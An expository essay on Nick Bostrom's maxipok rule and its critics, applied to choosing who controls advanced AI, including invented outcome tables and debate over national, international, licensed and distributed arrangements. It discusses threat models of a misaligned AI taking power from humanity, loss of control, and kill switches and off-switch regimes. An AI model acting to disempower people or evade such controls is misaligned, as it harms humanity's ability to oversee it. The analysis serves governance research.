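# Maxipok and existential-risk minimization as rules for choosing how advanced AI is controlled

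## The rule and the choice of who controls dangerous AI

Maxipok is a rule of thumb in ethics for decisions that affect the whole future of humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed it, and its name is short for "maximize the probability of an OK outcome". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013) defines an OK outcome as "any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe happens if intelligent life from Earth dies out too early, or if it survives but permanently loses most of its chance of a good future.

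Maxipok bears on who may build and hold the most dangerous AI systems, and who can stop them. If a single project holds them, fewer people can misuse them, but anyone who seizes that project might rule permanently. Spreading them among many independent developers makes it harder for anyone to rule alone, but puts more people in a position to cause a disaster through malice or carelessness. Either danger can end in existential catastrophe, so someone who follows maxipok has to add up the chances of catastrophe from both under each arrangement and compare the totals.

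### Where the rule comes from

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) gave the first version of maxipok, eleven years before the one people usually quote. It used the terms "okay outcome" and "existential disaster", and described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing, a term from economics, means taking an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. The description fits only half of the rule, because someone who follows maxipok treats every okay outcome as good enough but still tries to make the chance of getting one as high as possible.

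A year later, in *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) reached nearly the same rule without using the word "Maxipok". He argued that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, could simplify "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" to "Minimize existential risk!" because reducing existential risk is the most effective way to serve their aim. His advice was different for utilitarians who care only about people who exist now or will exist anyway. They have a reason to want advanced technology quickly, while those people are still alive to enjoy it, so they have to weigh speed against safety.

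The 2013 paper addresses maxipok to anyone who acts out of an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and it qualifies the rule. Bostrom writes that maxipok is at best a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", because there are moral ends other than preventing existential catastrophe. He denies that reducing existential risk is right by definition, since one existential catastrophe could be good if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. He claims only that, "given certain assumptions", deciding rightly comes down to following maxipok.

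He also meant the rule to help altruists set priorities, so that they do not waste scarce effort on projects that feel good and achieve little. Mistakes in applying it matter more when the choice is who controls AI, because a government may set up an institution that nobody can later dismantle, whereas a donor who funds the wrong research can change course next year.

The name "Maxipok" has acquired a second meaning in recent debate. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi 2026) restates Bostrom's instruction, then replaces it with a more precise claim, which it also calls Maxipok. The claim is that, in the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in its effect on the probability of existential catastrophe. This is a claim about the world, and someone could reject it and still find the instruction useful.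 A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, pointed out the substitution and objected less to the paper, which is open about it, than to the post.

### How it differs from its neighbours

Maxipok is easiest to confuse with the maximization of expected value. To find the expected value of an action, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

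EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is the action, o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if one takes the action, and V(o) is how good that outcome would be. Under maxipok one compares actions by a single probability:

P(OK | a) = 1 − P(existential catastrophe | a)

Someone applying the second formula only has to sort outcomes into OK and not OK, without measuring how good each one is. Suppose every OK outcome had the same value H and every existential catastrophe had the same lower value L. The expected value of an action a would then be L + (H − L) × P(OK | a), which increases with the probability of an OK outcome, so the two rules would always pick the same action. If some OK futures are much better than others, or some catastrophes much worse, the rules may pick different actions.

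The probabilities in both formulas are degrees of belief. Bostrom means roughly the confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have in an outcome, given the evidence now available. In this sense, a dark cave is unsafe for anyone who cannot tell whether a lion lives there, even if it is empty. This is important for AI because there is no record of past takeovers from which to estimate a frequency. Two well-informed people can apply the same rule to the same two arrangements and disagree about which one it favours.

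Minimizing the chance of human extinction is a narrower aim than maxipok. MacAskill and Assadi point out that extinction is neither necessary nor sufficient for existential catastrophe, and they describe catastrophes that people survive. In one, a stable totalitarian regime permanently rules the world. In another, a misaligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human, with aims its makers did not intend) strips humanity of power but preserves the species. Extinction is only one of Bostrom's four classes of existential catastrophe. Suppose a measure cuts the risk of extinction by one percentage point but raises the risk of permanent tyranny by two. It is an improvement if the aim is to minimize extinction risk, but it makes things worse under maxipok, as long as permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe.

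By Bostrom's definition, an outcome can also count as OK despite a great deal of suffering. A world that comes through a recoverable catastrophe, which may kill very many people but does not permanently ruin humanity's prospects, has reached an OK outcome.

Bostrom takes most care to distinguish maxipok from maximin, the principle of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. He rejects maximin, which sounds natural for a cautious person facing a possible apocalypse, because no action removes the possibility of extinction. For example, a vacuum phase transition, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached, might have begun in a remote galaxy a billion years ago and be about to arrive. Since the worst case always includes extinction, worst cases can differ only in how well people fare before it. Maximin therefore favours the action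 with the greatest benefits if the end is near, which Bostrom says means everyone should start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

Maximin ignores probabilities. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance have the same worst case, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the first. Because no arrangement for controlling AI will bring the chance to zero, the principle is of little help in choosing among them. Bostrom notes that this argument does not necessarily apply to a different principle that welfare economists also call maximin, which comes from the philosopher John Rawls and concerns the expectations of the worst-off classes in society.

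### Four ways to control dangerous AI

A control architecture is the arrangement that determines who may build, hold and run dangerous AI, and who can stop them. Bostrom proposed a similar arrangement for self-replicating nanotechnology in *Existential Risks*, where he first stated maxipok. States would restrict the technology's uses and monitor compliance until they had deployed reliable defences. They would press unwilling countries to join, and use force as a last resort. By 2013 he was arguing that civilization cannot last if some discovery gives many individuals immense destructive power, with no defence against it and no way to keep it from them, because somebody will use it. But he added in a note that global coordination strong enough to monitor everyone all the time would, without adequate safeguards, create very significant existential risks of its own, such as a repressive totalitarian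 regime.

Current proposals mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the work that people do. Most of these proposals fit one of four designs.

Under the first option, a single government runs the only project allowed to build the most capable systems. Supporters often speak of a Manhattan Project for AI, after the American programme that built the atomic bomb, though Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. In the United States, Ackerman (2026) argues for state control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, saying that oligarchs should not hold what he regards as a weapon of mass destruction. Adam Thierer argues against state control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

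A national project is most vulnerable to capture by a faction. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the original Manhattan Project, and that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. He thinks AGI might make coups easier, because it could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of the military. A plotter who commands automated police needs fewer people to obey him. An American project would also leave 95.8% of the world's population with no ownership or influence, and rival powers would have strong reasons to start their own projects. A national project would therefore put control in one place only if the country could stop others from building AGI, or if no one else were close to building it.

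An international project would divide authority over one set of AI systems among several governments. *An international project to develop AGI*, a working note from the research organization Forethought, describes an unusually detailed version modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Nine countries would found the project: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would need the project's approval before training any model with more than 10^27 computing operations. The project would divide its encrypted model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained system) among the founders, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the project's data centres.

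According to Forethought, most of the benefit comes from having a monopoly on AGI development and from making it hard for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. The proposed voting rules leave little margin on the second condition. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to carry ordinary decisions alone, and the check on it is a list of major decisions that need two-thirds. These include the constraints on the AI's written constitution, which should prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. Forethought is tentative about the whole idea, and its main worries include bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentration of power. Theft is another worry, and Bostrom doubts that an internationalized project could keep its secrets, particularly if it drew its staff from nearly 200 countries.

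A third design leaves development to a few firms working under government licence. One example is Bostrom's open global investment model, in which one or more companies build AGI under rules set by the host government, and investors all over the world can buy shares. He calls it "basically the status quo", though imperfectly realized. The government could forbid a product, or halt the development of more advanced models until the firm met safety standards. With several firms, the main weakness is competition, because a company that holds back a harmful product may lose the profit to one that does not. Speed is a problem even with one firm, because drafting regulation takes time. Bostrom expects that in a fast transition much would depend on the judgement and values of whoever held key positions. He takes no position on whether there should be one firm or several, though his model is a single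 centre in the first case and a distributed system in the second.

Finally, many developers and defenders might hold powerful AI at once, with states, companies and independent groups using their systems to detect and block one another's attacks. No single seizure of power would then decide the whole outcome. MacAskill and Assadi include distributed power in the institutions that govern AGI, with no country or company predominant, among the ways to improve the long-run future. The danger is misuse, which grows with the number of people who have access. Bostrom observes that small groups never acquired nuclear weapons because these need fissile material, which is rare and expensive. Someone who has an AI model's weights needs no such material, although running a large model still takes many chips. The outcome then depends on whether defence keeps up with attack. In the case of nanotechnology,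 Bostrom wanted defensive systems in place before many independent powers acquired offensive ones, since a technology that many share is extremely hard to withdraw.

AI takeover, in which a misaligned system takes power from people, is possible under all four designs because it requires only one developer to build such a system and fail to contain it. Theft can turn one design into another. If a rival steals the weights of a single project, there are then two projects, and the defenders may not have prepared for the second.

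### An invented example

The numbers in the table are invented to illustrate the comparison and are not forecasts. Under single-centre control, one project or authority holds the most dangerous capabilities, such as a national project, an international project or a licensed monopoly. Under distributed control, several independent developers, states or defenders hold them and check one another.

| Outcome (invented probabilities) | Single-centre control | Distributed control |
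|---|---:|---:|
| Extinction or AI takeover | 4% | 9% |
| Permanent tyranny | 10% | 2% |
| Free survival after a recoverable catastrophe | 6% | 19% |
| Free survival without one | 80% | 70% |
| Total | 100% | 100% |

The four outcomes do not overlap, and together they cover every case. Permanent tyranny is rule by a person or small group that seizes the control system and is never removed. "Free" survival means only that humanity has escaped both takeover and permanent tyranny, so the society may still be unjust or unhappy. The example assumes a common view that a single centre lowers the risk of takeover and of large disasters but raises the risk that somebody captures it. A critic of centralization could reasonably dispute that it lowers the first two risks, and an advocate could reasonably dispute how much it raises the risk of capture.

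## The case for choosing by the probability of an acceptable outcome

The main argument for maxipok starts from how much an existential catastrophe would destroy. Bostrom borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace with two nuclear wars, one that kills 99% of the world's people and one that kills everyone. Parfit believed most people think the greater difference is between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because the second also prevents all later generations from existing, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years.

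### Counting future lives

Bostrom turns this into arithmetic. If the Earth can support a billion people for a billion years, it has room for 10^18 years of human life, or 10^16 lives of about a century each. A percentage point is 10^−2, so a millionth of a percentage point is 10^−8. The expected value of cutting existential risk by that much is

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

That is a hundred million lives, or a hundred times a million. Bostrom calls this his most conservative estimate, because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Including them gives at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length. Even if that figure has only a 1% chance of being right, he writes, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His own inputs actually give a result ten billion times higher than that, though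 nothing in the argument depends on it.)

The calculation assumes that the value of lives adds up, and that a life counts the same whenever it is lived and whether or not the person already exists. Someone who cares much less about people who may never be born can reject it. Bostrom therefore looks for support outside utilitarianism. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, sees the future of humanity as a shared project that deserves loyalty, and an existential catastrophe would end or cripple that project. People may also owe it to their ancestors to pass on what they inherited. These views give a reason to avoid catastrophe, but Bostrom accepts that they may give avoiding it less priority than the calculation does.

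He also admits in a note that extremely small probabilities raise unresolved problems. These are less of a worry when choosing between ways of controlling AI. The risks of two architectures might easily differ by whole percentage points, so the argument does not have to rely on extremely small probabilities.

### Keeping the choice open

A second argument appeals to option value, the benefit of being able to choose later, when one knows more. People today may be wrong about what makes a future good. Bostrom argues that if humanity is deeply unsure of its ultimate aims, it should protect its ability to recognize what is valuable and to steer towards it. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie that offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a terrible future that looked best at the time. A superintelligent AI that faithfully carried out its instructions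 would pose much the same danger.

Bostrom would like humanity to become wiser, better coordinated and more capable before it makes such choices, without corrupting its values. An existential catastrophe would take that chance away, so avoiding one is necessary. It is not sufficient, because people could still irreversibly settle some very large questions, such as who owns the resources of other star systems. Someone who cares mainly about option value might prefer to judge an architecture by how easily people could change it later, and treat the probability of an OK outcome as a rough substitute.

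Keeping options open can also require further technological development. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket in mid-air, which could save fuel by hovering but would crash when the fuel ran out, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space. One of his classes of existential catastrophe is permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops mature technology. If a permanent ban on advanced AI had that effect, it would fail under maxipok.

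### Simpler estimates and easier agreements

Maxipok is also easier to apply than expected value, which requires a scale for valuing every kind of future, including those in which digital minds vastly outnumber people. There is no agreed scale of this kind. Maxipok requires only knowing which architecture is more likely to lead to an OK outcome, so any danger that is equally likely under both, such as an asteroid impact, can be ignored.

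If permanent tyranny counts as an existential catastrophe, the probability of an OK outcome in the invented example above is 86% under single-centre control and 89% under distributed control, so maxipok favours distributed control. On Bostrom's most conservative estimate of the number of future lives, the three-point difference is worth 300 trillion lives.

Even one probability is hard to get right. Bostrom warns that the chance of a crucial mistake in a safety analysis may be greater than the risk the analysis estimates. Suppose engineers put the risk of losing control of an AI system at one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that their analysis is badly wrong, and a 10% risk of losing control in that case, the overall risk is about one in a thousand, almost all of it from the possible mistake. An untried architecture is likely to have a good deal of this hidden risk, however confident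 the calculation.

The other practical argument, made by a commenter replying to MacAskill and Assadi, is that rival states can coordinate around maxipok more easily because it does not seem to commit anyone to a particular future. The United States, China and Russia might agree not to do things that would end the world, but they would find it much harder to agree on which values to lock in, or even on a procedure for deciding. The commenter worried that moving away from maxipok leads towards "pivotal acts", drastic steps by which one actor settles the outcome for everybody.

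This is plausible for extinction, which presumably no government wants. It is less plausible for other kinds of existential catastrophe, since each rival may regard the other's victory as a permanent tyranny. A common aim makes an agreement possible, but each state also has to be confident that the others will keep to it. Bostrom observes in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) that although both superpowers accepted the danger of nuclear annihilation during the Cold War, decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

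### Surveillance and global governance

The same paper shows how far this kind of reasoning might take a government. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful to some degree, or mixed), but the urn may also hold a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His main illustration is a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

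According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone opposes, and no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

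Bostrom suggests that halving the number of such people might cut the risk from very easy weapons by only 5% or 10%, because it is very uncertain whether a disaster would take one of them or thousands. Some vulnerabilities don't depend on such people at all. He notes that in a race to build superintelligence, the leading developer may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who will take greater risks.

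He concludes that general protection would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world GDP. States could not build it quickly once a threat appeared, so he considers building it in advance and keeping it largely on standby.

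Bostrom claims only that the hypothesis gives a reason to do this, with a strength roughly proportional to how likely the hypothesis is to be true. He leaves others to weigh the reasons against it and does not say that anyone should do it, all things considered. He concedes that a world government would be a "single point of failure", because if a pernicious ideology captured it, the regime might never let anyone try an alternative. In his 2013 paper, he also warns that people could exploit speculative risks to justify oppressive security bureaucracies and so increase existential risk.

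Someone who follows maxipok cannot adopt the argument unchanged, because Bostrom counts as devastation harms well short of existential catastrophe, such as the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in world GDP lasting over a decade. Under maxipok, only preventing disasters from which humanity would never recover counts in favour of the Panopticon, and any increase in the risk of permanent tyranny counts against it. The case for surveillance may still succeed, but it is harder to make.

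### Comparing regimes for AI

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare ways of governing AI by the disasters each might lead to. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, and they write for that team and not for MIRI as a whole. They consider four regimes:

- **Off switch and halt:** countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually use them.
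- **US national project:** the American government races to build superintelligence and tries to control AI development everywhere.
- **Light touch:** private companies develop AI with little government interference, much as they do now.
- **Threat of sabotage:** great powers slow each other's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them.

They rate each regime for four dangers. One is loss of control, in which AI disempowers humanity, and which they think would probably lead to extinction. Another is bad lock-in, such as a stable, global authoritarian regime.

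| Regime | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt does at least as well as every other regime on all four dangers, so anyone who accepts the ratings will prefer it, however they weigh the dangers. Choosing between the national project, which is a form of single-centre control, and the light-touch regime, which leaves AI with several companies, is much harder. Both have high risk ratings for loss of control. The national project does better on misuse but worse on war and lock-in. Many wars and cases of misuse would be recoverable, so to decide by maxipok one would need to know how likely each danger is to end in existential catastrophe, and Barnett and Scher give no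 probabilities.

The ratings also describe each regime as if it were already in place, but a government can only choose which one to attempt. Barnett and Scher list difficulty of implementation as a drawback of a halt. Applying maxipok to a halt therefore requires the probability of an OK outcome if governments attempt one, including the cases in which they fail and end up in one of the other regimes.

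For now, Barnett and Scher mainly ask humanity to "preserve the option to halt" by building the technical and legal means to shut down dangerous projects. This applies option value to AI policy. It should also be easier to agree on, since governments could build an off switch without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. A halt might last for decades, but it need not mean permanent stagnation, because the plan is to resume development once researchers know how to do it safely. Barnett and Scher accept that someone could abuse the switch for authoritarian ends. They think careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce that risk, though they still rate lock-in as "mid".

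### If the danger never passes

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, challenges the astronomical arithmetic on its own terms. He accepts expected value and is willing to count future people fully. In his simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)^2, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

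v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)^2 + v(1 − r)^3 + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% per century, which is close to several well-known estimates for this century, the future is worth only 4v. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f, while later centuries stay as dangerous as before, gains f × v. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human existence, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Even removing it gains only v, because the danger returns in the next century.

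This is far from Bostrom's result. His 10^16 lives amount to ten million centuries at a billion lives per century, and humanity can expect to last that long only if the risk is about one in ten million per century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point this century is worth about 50 lives in Thorstad's model, compared with Bostrom's hundred million. Thorstad later argued, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), that three common errors also inflate estimates of the value of reducing existential risk.

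The simple model may undervalue reducing risk, because later centuries could be much better than this one or contain many more people. But this adds less value when the risk is high. For example, if the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from today, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 495v if the risk is 2% per century, but only 4.5v if it is 20%.

Choices about control architectures allow a better reply, because an architecture might last. If it lowers the risk from 20% to 10% in every century, the future's value rises from 4v to 9v. That gain of 5v is ten times the gain from the same reduction in a single century. Governments therefore have a reason to care more about durable institutions than about temporary safety measures.

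Thorstad anticipates this reply. If the risk falls by a fraction f in every century, the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

Even cutting the risk in every century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, gains only 45v, which is large by ordinary standards but tiny compared with the value of ten million centuries. He also doubts that institutions founded today, or their successors, would still be reducing risk millions of years from now.

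Getting back to astronomical figures requires assuming that humanity is living through a "time of perils". On this view, which Thorstad traces to the astronomer Carl Sagan, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 16v. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth only 0.4v, because humanity will probably not survive to reach the safe period. The later risk must also be very low. If it is 1% per century after a two-century dangerous period, the cut is worth 1.6v.

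Bostrom's 2013 paper gives reasons to expect the risk to fall. A technologically mature civilization would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make, could use superintelligent advice, and could spread to other planets. Thorstad finds the last reason unconvincing for the risks that worry people most. Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids, but he doubts that a few Martian colonists could hold out against a superintelligent machine that controlled the Earth. He is also sceptical that humanity will soon become wise enough, or invest enough in safety as it grows richer, to bring the risk down as far as the argument requires.

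He sets aside the argument that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilization under the control of a single entity that could manage existential risks. If that is right, single-centre control would have a very large advantage, since it could make every later century safer. But that advantage has to be weighed against the added risk of permanent tyranny.

Thorstad's model weakens the claim that existential risk outweighs everything else more than it weakens maxipok as a way of ranking architectures. If two lasting architectures offer equally good centuries, the one with the lower risk leads to the better future, however high the risk is. If the riskier one offers better centuries, it can rank higher. Lowering the risk from 20% to 10% in every century multiplies the future's value by 2.25, but so does making every century 2.25 times as good while leaving the risk at 20%.

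## The objection from expected value

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, the philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi share Bostrom's concern for the long-term future and agree that reducing existential risk is important. But they think other actions, such as those that make every century better rather than safer, may have as much expected value. Someone who follows maxipok may, in their view, overlook these actions or even do harm.

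### Existential impact and trajectory impact

MacAskill and Assadi split the value of an action into two parts. They compare the action, x, with a baseline, b, which is to waste the time or money one could have spent on it. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes it and no such catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If every existential catastrophe counts as zero, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has PbKb. The difference is

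ΔEV = PxKx − PbKb

Adding PxKb and subtracting it again changes nothing, but allows one to regroup the terms:

ΔEV = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, from changing the chance of existential catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. Expected value can be pictured as the area of a rectangle P wide and K tall. Reducing existential risk makes the rectangle wider and improving the surviving futures makes it taller, but someone who follows maxipok considers only the width.

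In a case they call Strong World Government, advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. By forming a strong world government, states could cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%. But this government would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, which would make the future worth 5% less at all later times. If the future is worth 1 without the world government, then Pb = 0.99, Px = 1, Kb = 1 and Kx = 0.95, so

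ΔEV = (1 − 0.99) × 1 + 1 × (0.95 − 1) = 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04

Under maxipok, states should form the world government because it raises the chance of an OK outcome from 99% to 100%. But forming it loses five times as much expected value as it gains, so states that maximize expected value should not form it.

The result depends on how long the threat lasts. If a 1% risk of extinction recurred every century, the total risk over six centuries would be 5.9%. A world government that removed all of it would then be worth the 5% loss, as long as most of the future's value lies beyond those centuries. The objection is therefore strongest against permanent institutions set up to deal with a temporary danger. A permanent monopoly on AI would be one of these if the dangerous period lasted only a few decades.

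### An earlier exchange

Nick Beckstead raised much the same objection almost thirteen years earlier in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument* (2013). He agreed with Bostrom that humanity's long-term potential is extremely important, but he denied that this is strong evidence that reducing existential risk is the best way to fulfil it. Many other actions might change the world's long-term trajectory, and the future's enormous size is a reason to care about all of them. He later recommended thinking of AI as a source of long-term technological and cultural lock-in rather than as a global catastrophic risk.

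In a reply that MacAskill and Assadi quote, Bostrom conceded part of the point. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and is "a less useful tool" if many plausible futures lie at every point in between. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and many civilizations that start out good enough might approach the best possible course over time.

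A commenter on Beckstead's post defended maxipok by pointing to other thresholds, such as whether an AI that rapidly became extremely powerful would be friendly to people. Beckstead accepted that some futures have thresholds but thought a decentralized world of markets or democracies might get better or worse by degrees. If so, maxipok is less reliable for judging distributed control, where many small differences could add up, than for judging a single project that might settle the outcome all at once.

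### Why Dichotomy would support maxipok

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's idea into a precise claim they call Dichotomy. It concerns how much intelligent life of human origin changes the value of the universe. According to Dichotomy, almost all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one worth little or nothing and the other worth a great deal, and nobody can move a future outside them.

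To get from Dichotomy to maxipok, they add two assumptions that they consider fairly innocuous. The first is that people can meaningfully change the total probability of the bad cluster, and the second is that differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the two. Trajectory impact is then always small compared with existential impact, so an action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best at reducing existential risk. For example, they suggest that an action with 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would need to have 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

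The second assumption has to be stricter than it sounds. In Strong World Government, the two surviving futures are worth 1 and 0.95, and someone could easily put both in the good cluster. The difference is only a twentieth of the gap between the good cluster and zero, but it outweighs a one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk. If no one can reduce that risk by more than one percentage point, maxipok is reliable only if good futures differ in value by much less than 1%.

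Dichotomy also looks implausible at first sight. If one person ruled the world permanently, the future could presumably have any value from terrible to excellent, depending on what that person wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still think there are interesting arguments for Dichotomy, and they consider three.

### Do good societies converge?

One argument develops Bostrom's suggestion that good civilizations keep improving. MacAskill and Assadi compare this idea to a planet's gravity, which pulls in objects that come close enough, while those far enough away escape. On their reading, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve perhaps 90%.

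They reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who need not respond to competition or cultural evolution. The dictator might discover what is morally valuable and not care. Even if knowing what is good were enough to motivate anyone, a dictator who liked existing arrangements could choose never to find out.

A more technical version of the argument starts from how people spend money as they grow richer. Suppose someone's preferences have the form

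U = f(x) + g(y)

where x is spending on oneself, y is spending on moral goods, f flattens out as x increases, and g keeps rising at a roughly constant rate. If U = 1,000 ln(x) + y, for example, an extra unit of spending on oneself adds 1,000/x and an extra unit of moral spending adds 1. This person will spend the first 1,000 units on themselves and everything after that on moral goods. With a fortune of a million units, 99.9% goes to moral goods. If future people are rich enough, then, even a weak concern for morality might lead them to devote almost everything to it.

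MacAskill and Assadi answer that this argument applies to any desire that does not fade with wealth, moral or not. Some people might want to live as long as possible or collect as many star systems as they can. Competition can also make a limited desire unlimited. Someone who wants to be the richest person in the world stops wanting more once they are, but if many people want this, they can compete forever. Even people with moral aims might be mistaken about what is good and, for example, fill the universe with temples to their god.

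A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was more hopeful that moral aims would converge. People who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, might reach similar views once they had shared all their information, though people with fixed aims, such as helping chickens or helping cows, would not. This convergence would make futures more alike, but only if the people who want to do what is right end up in charge, which depends partly on the control architecture.

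### Does value have a ceiling?

A different defence of Dichotomy is that near-best futures are easy to reach because there is a limit to how good a future can be. MacAskill and Assadi give bounded total utilitarianism as an example:

V(o) = f(Σ vi(o))

Here vi(o) is the well-being of individual i in outcome o, and f is an increasing function that never passes a certain limit, such as the hyperbolic tangent, tanh. Suppose a pleasant future brings the input of f to 3. Since tanh(3) is about 0.995, this future has 99.5% of the greatest possible value, and one with ten times as much well-being would be less than 1% better. Almost all of the possible value would then depend on surviving in reasonable shape.

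They admit that the idea is intuitive. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are wonderfully happy and free, in a world where bargaining has replaced war and nature has recovered. By their own common-sense intuitions, no future is good enough to justify giving up this utopia for a 0.1% chance of that future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction.

But the ceiling would have to be low enough that most surviving futures come close to it, and high enough that the present world does not, or there would be little to gain from a long future. A ceiling also makes the value of an action today depend on how well ancient societies or alien civilizations have fared, which seems absurd. And if the universe already contains a huge amount of well-being, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range, the curve relating value to well-being is almost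 straight, so someone who accepts a ceiling would make much the same decisions as someone who does not.

Suffering causes a worse problem. Even if there is a limit to how good the future can be, there is probably no limit to how bad it can be, since a hell ten times as large seems about ten times as bad. Humanity could reach roughly 10^22 star systems. If a utopia in one of them is already close to the upper limit, but a hell would keep getting worse as it spread to the others, the worst future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Humanity's survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of that worst future were more than about one in 10^22, and promoting extinction could be one of the best things to do, which is the opposite of what Bostrom wants from maxipok.

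The commenter who was hopeful about moral aims also thought vast populations with lives not worth living were very unlikely, because people with such lives would end them if they could. But for the argument to hold despite the ceiling, the chance of such a future would have to be below one in 10^22, and it is hard to see how anyone could be that confident.

### Are the best uses of resources far better than the rest?

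The third argument for Dichotomy is that the best use of resources may be far better than almost any other. MacAskill and Assadi use the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is the only good, for example, valorium would be whatever computer hardware generates the most pleasure per joule. A civilization that made valorium would have a future so good that a future spent making anything else would be worth almost nothing by comparison. More precisely, the claim is that other good uses of resources are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best ones.

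Even if this were true, it would make maxipok a very different rule in practice. A free, peaceful and happy civilization that never made valorium would belong to the bad cluster, so a government could no longer assume that freedom and survival were enough for an OK outcome.

The evidence on how intense pleasure can get is thin. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But the perceived intensity of light, sound and weight rises roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work in a similar way, which would make extreme peaks less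 likely. Both patterns could be real, since holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, even if holding one baby is vastly better than eating ice cream.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between two prospects. One is a guaranteed ten years as good as the best experiences of their lives. The other is a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience, and otherwise ten years of neutral experience. Someone who prefers the guarantee must think the best possible experience is less than a thousand times as good as the best they have had, unless they are simply averse to risk.

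That person may lack imagination. Evolution may also have limited human joy, since an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can never gain nearly as much in so short a time. This would explain why it is easier to cause terrible pain than rapturous joy. Other kinds of mind might not have this limit. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about the whole claim. They reject only the argument that the best uses must be far more valuable than the likely ones because almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Rare arrangements can still be made deliberately, as General Motors does when it makes working cars.

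### Divided resources and moral uncertainty

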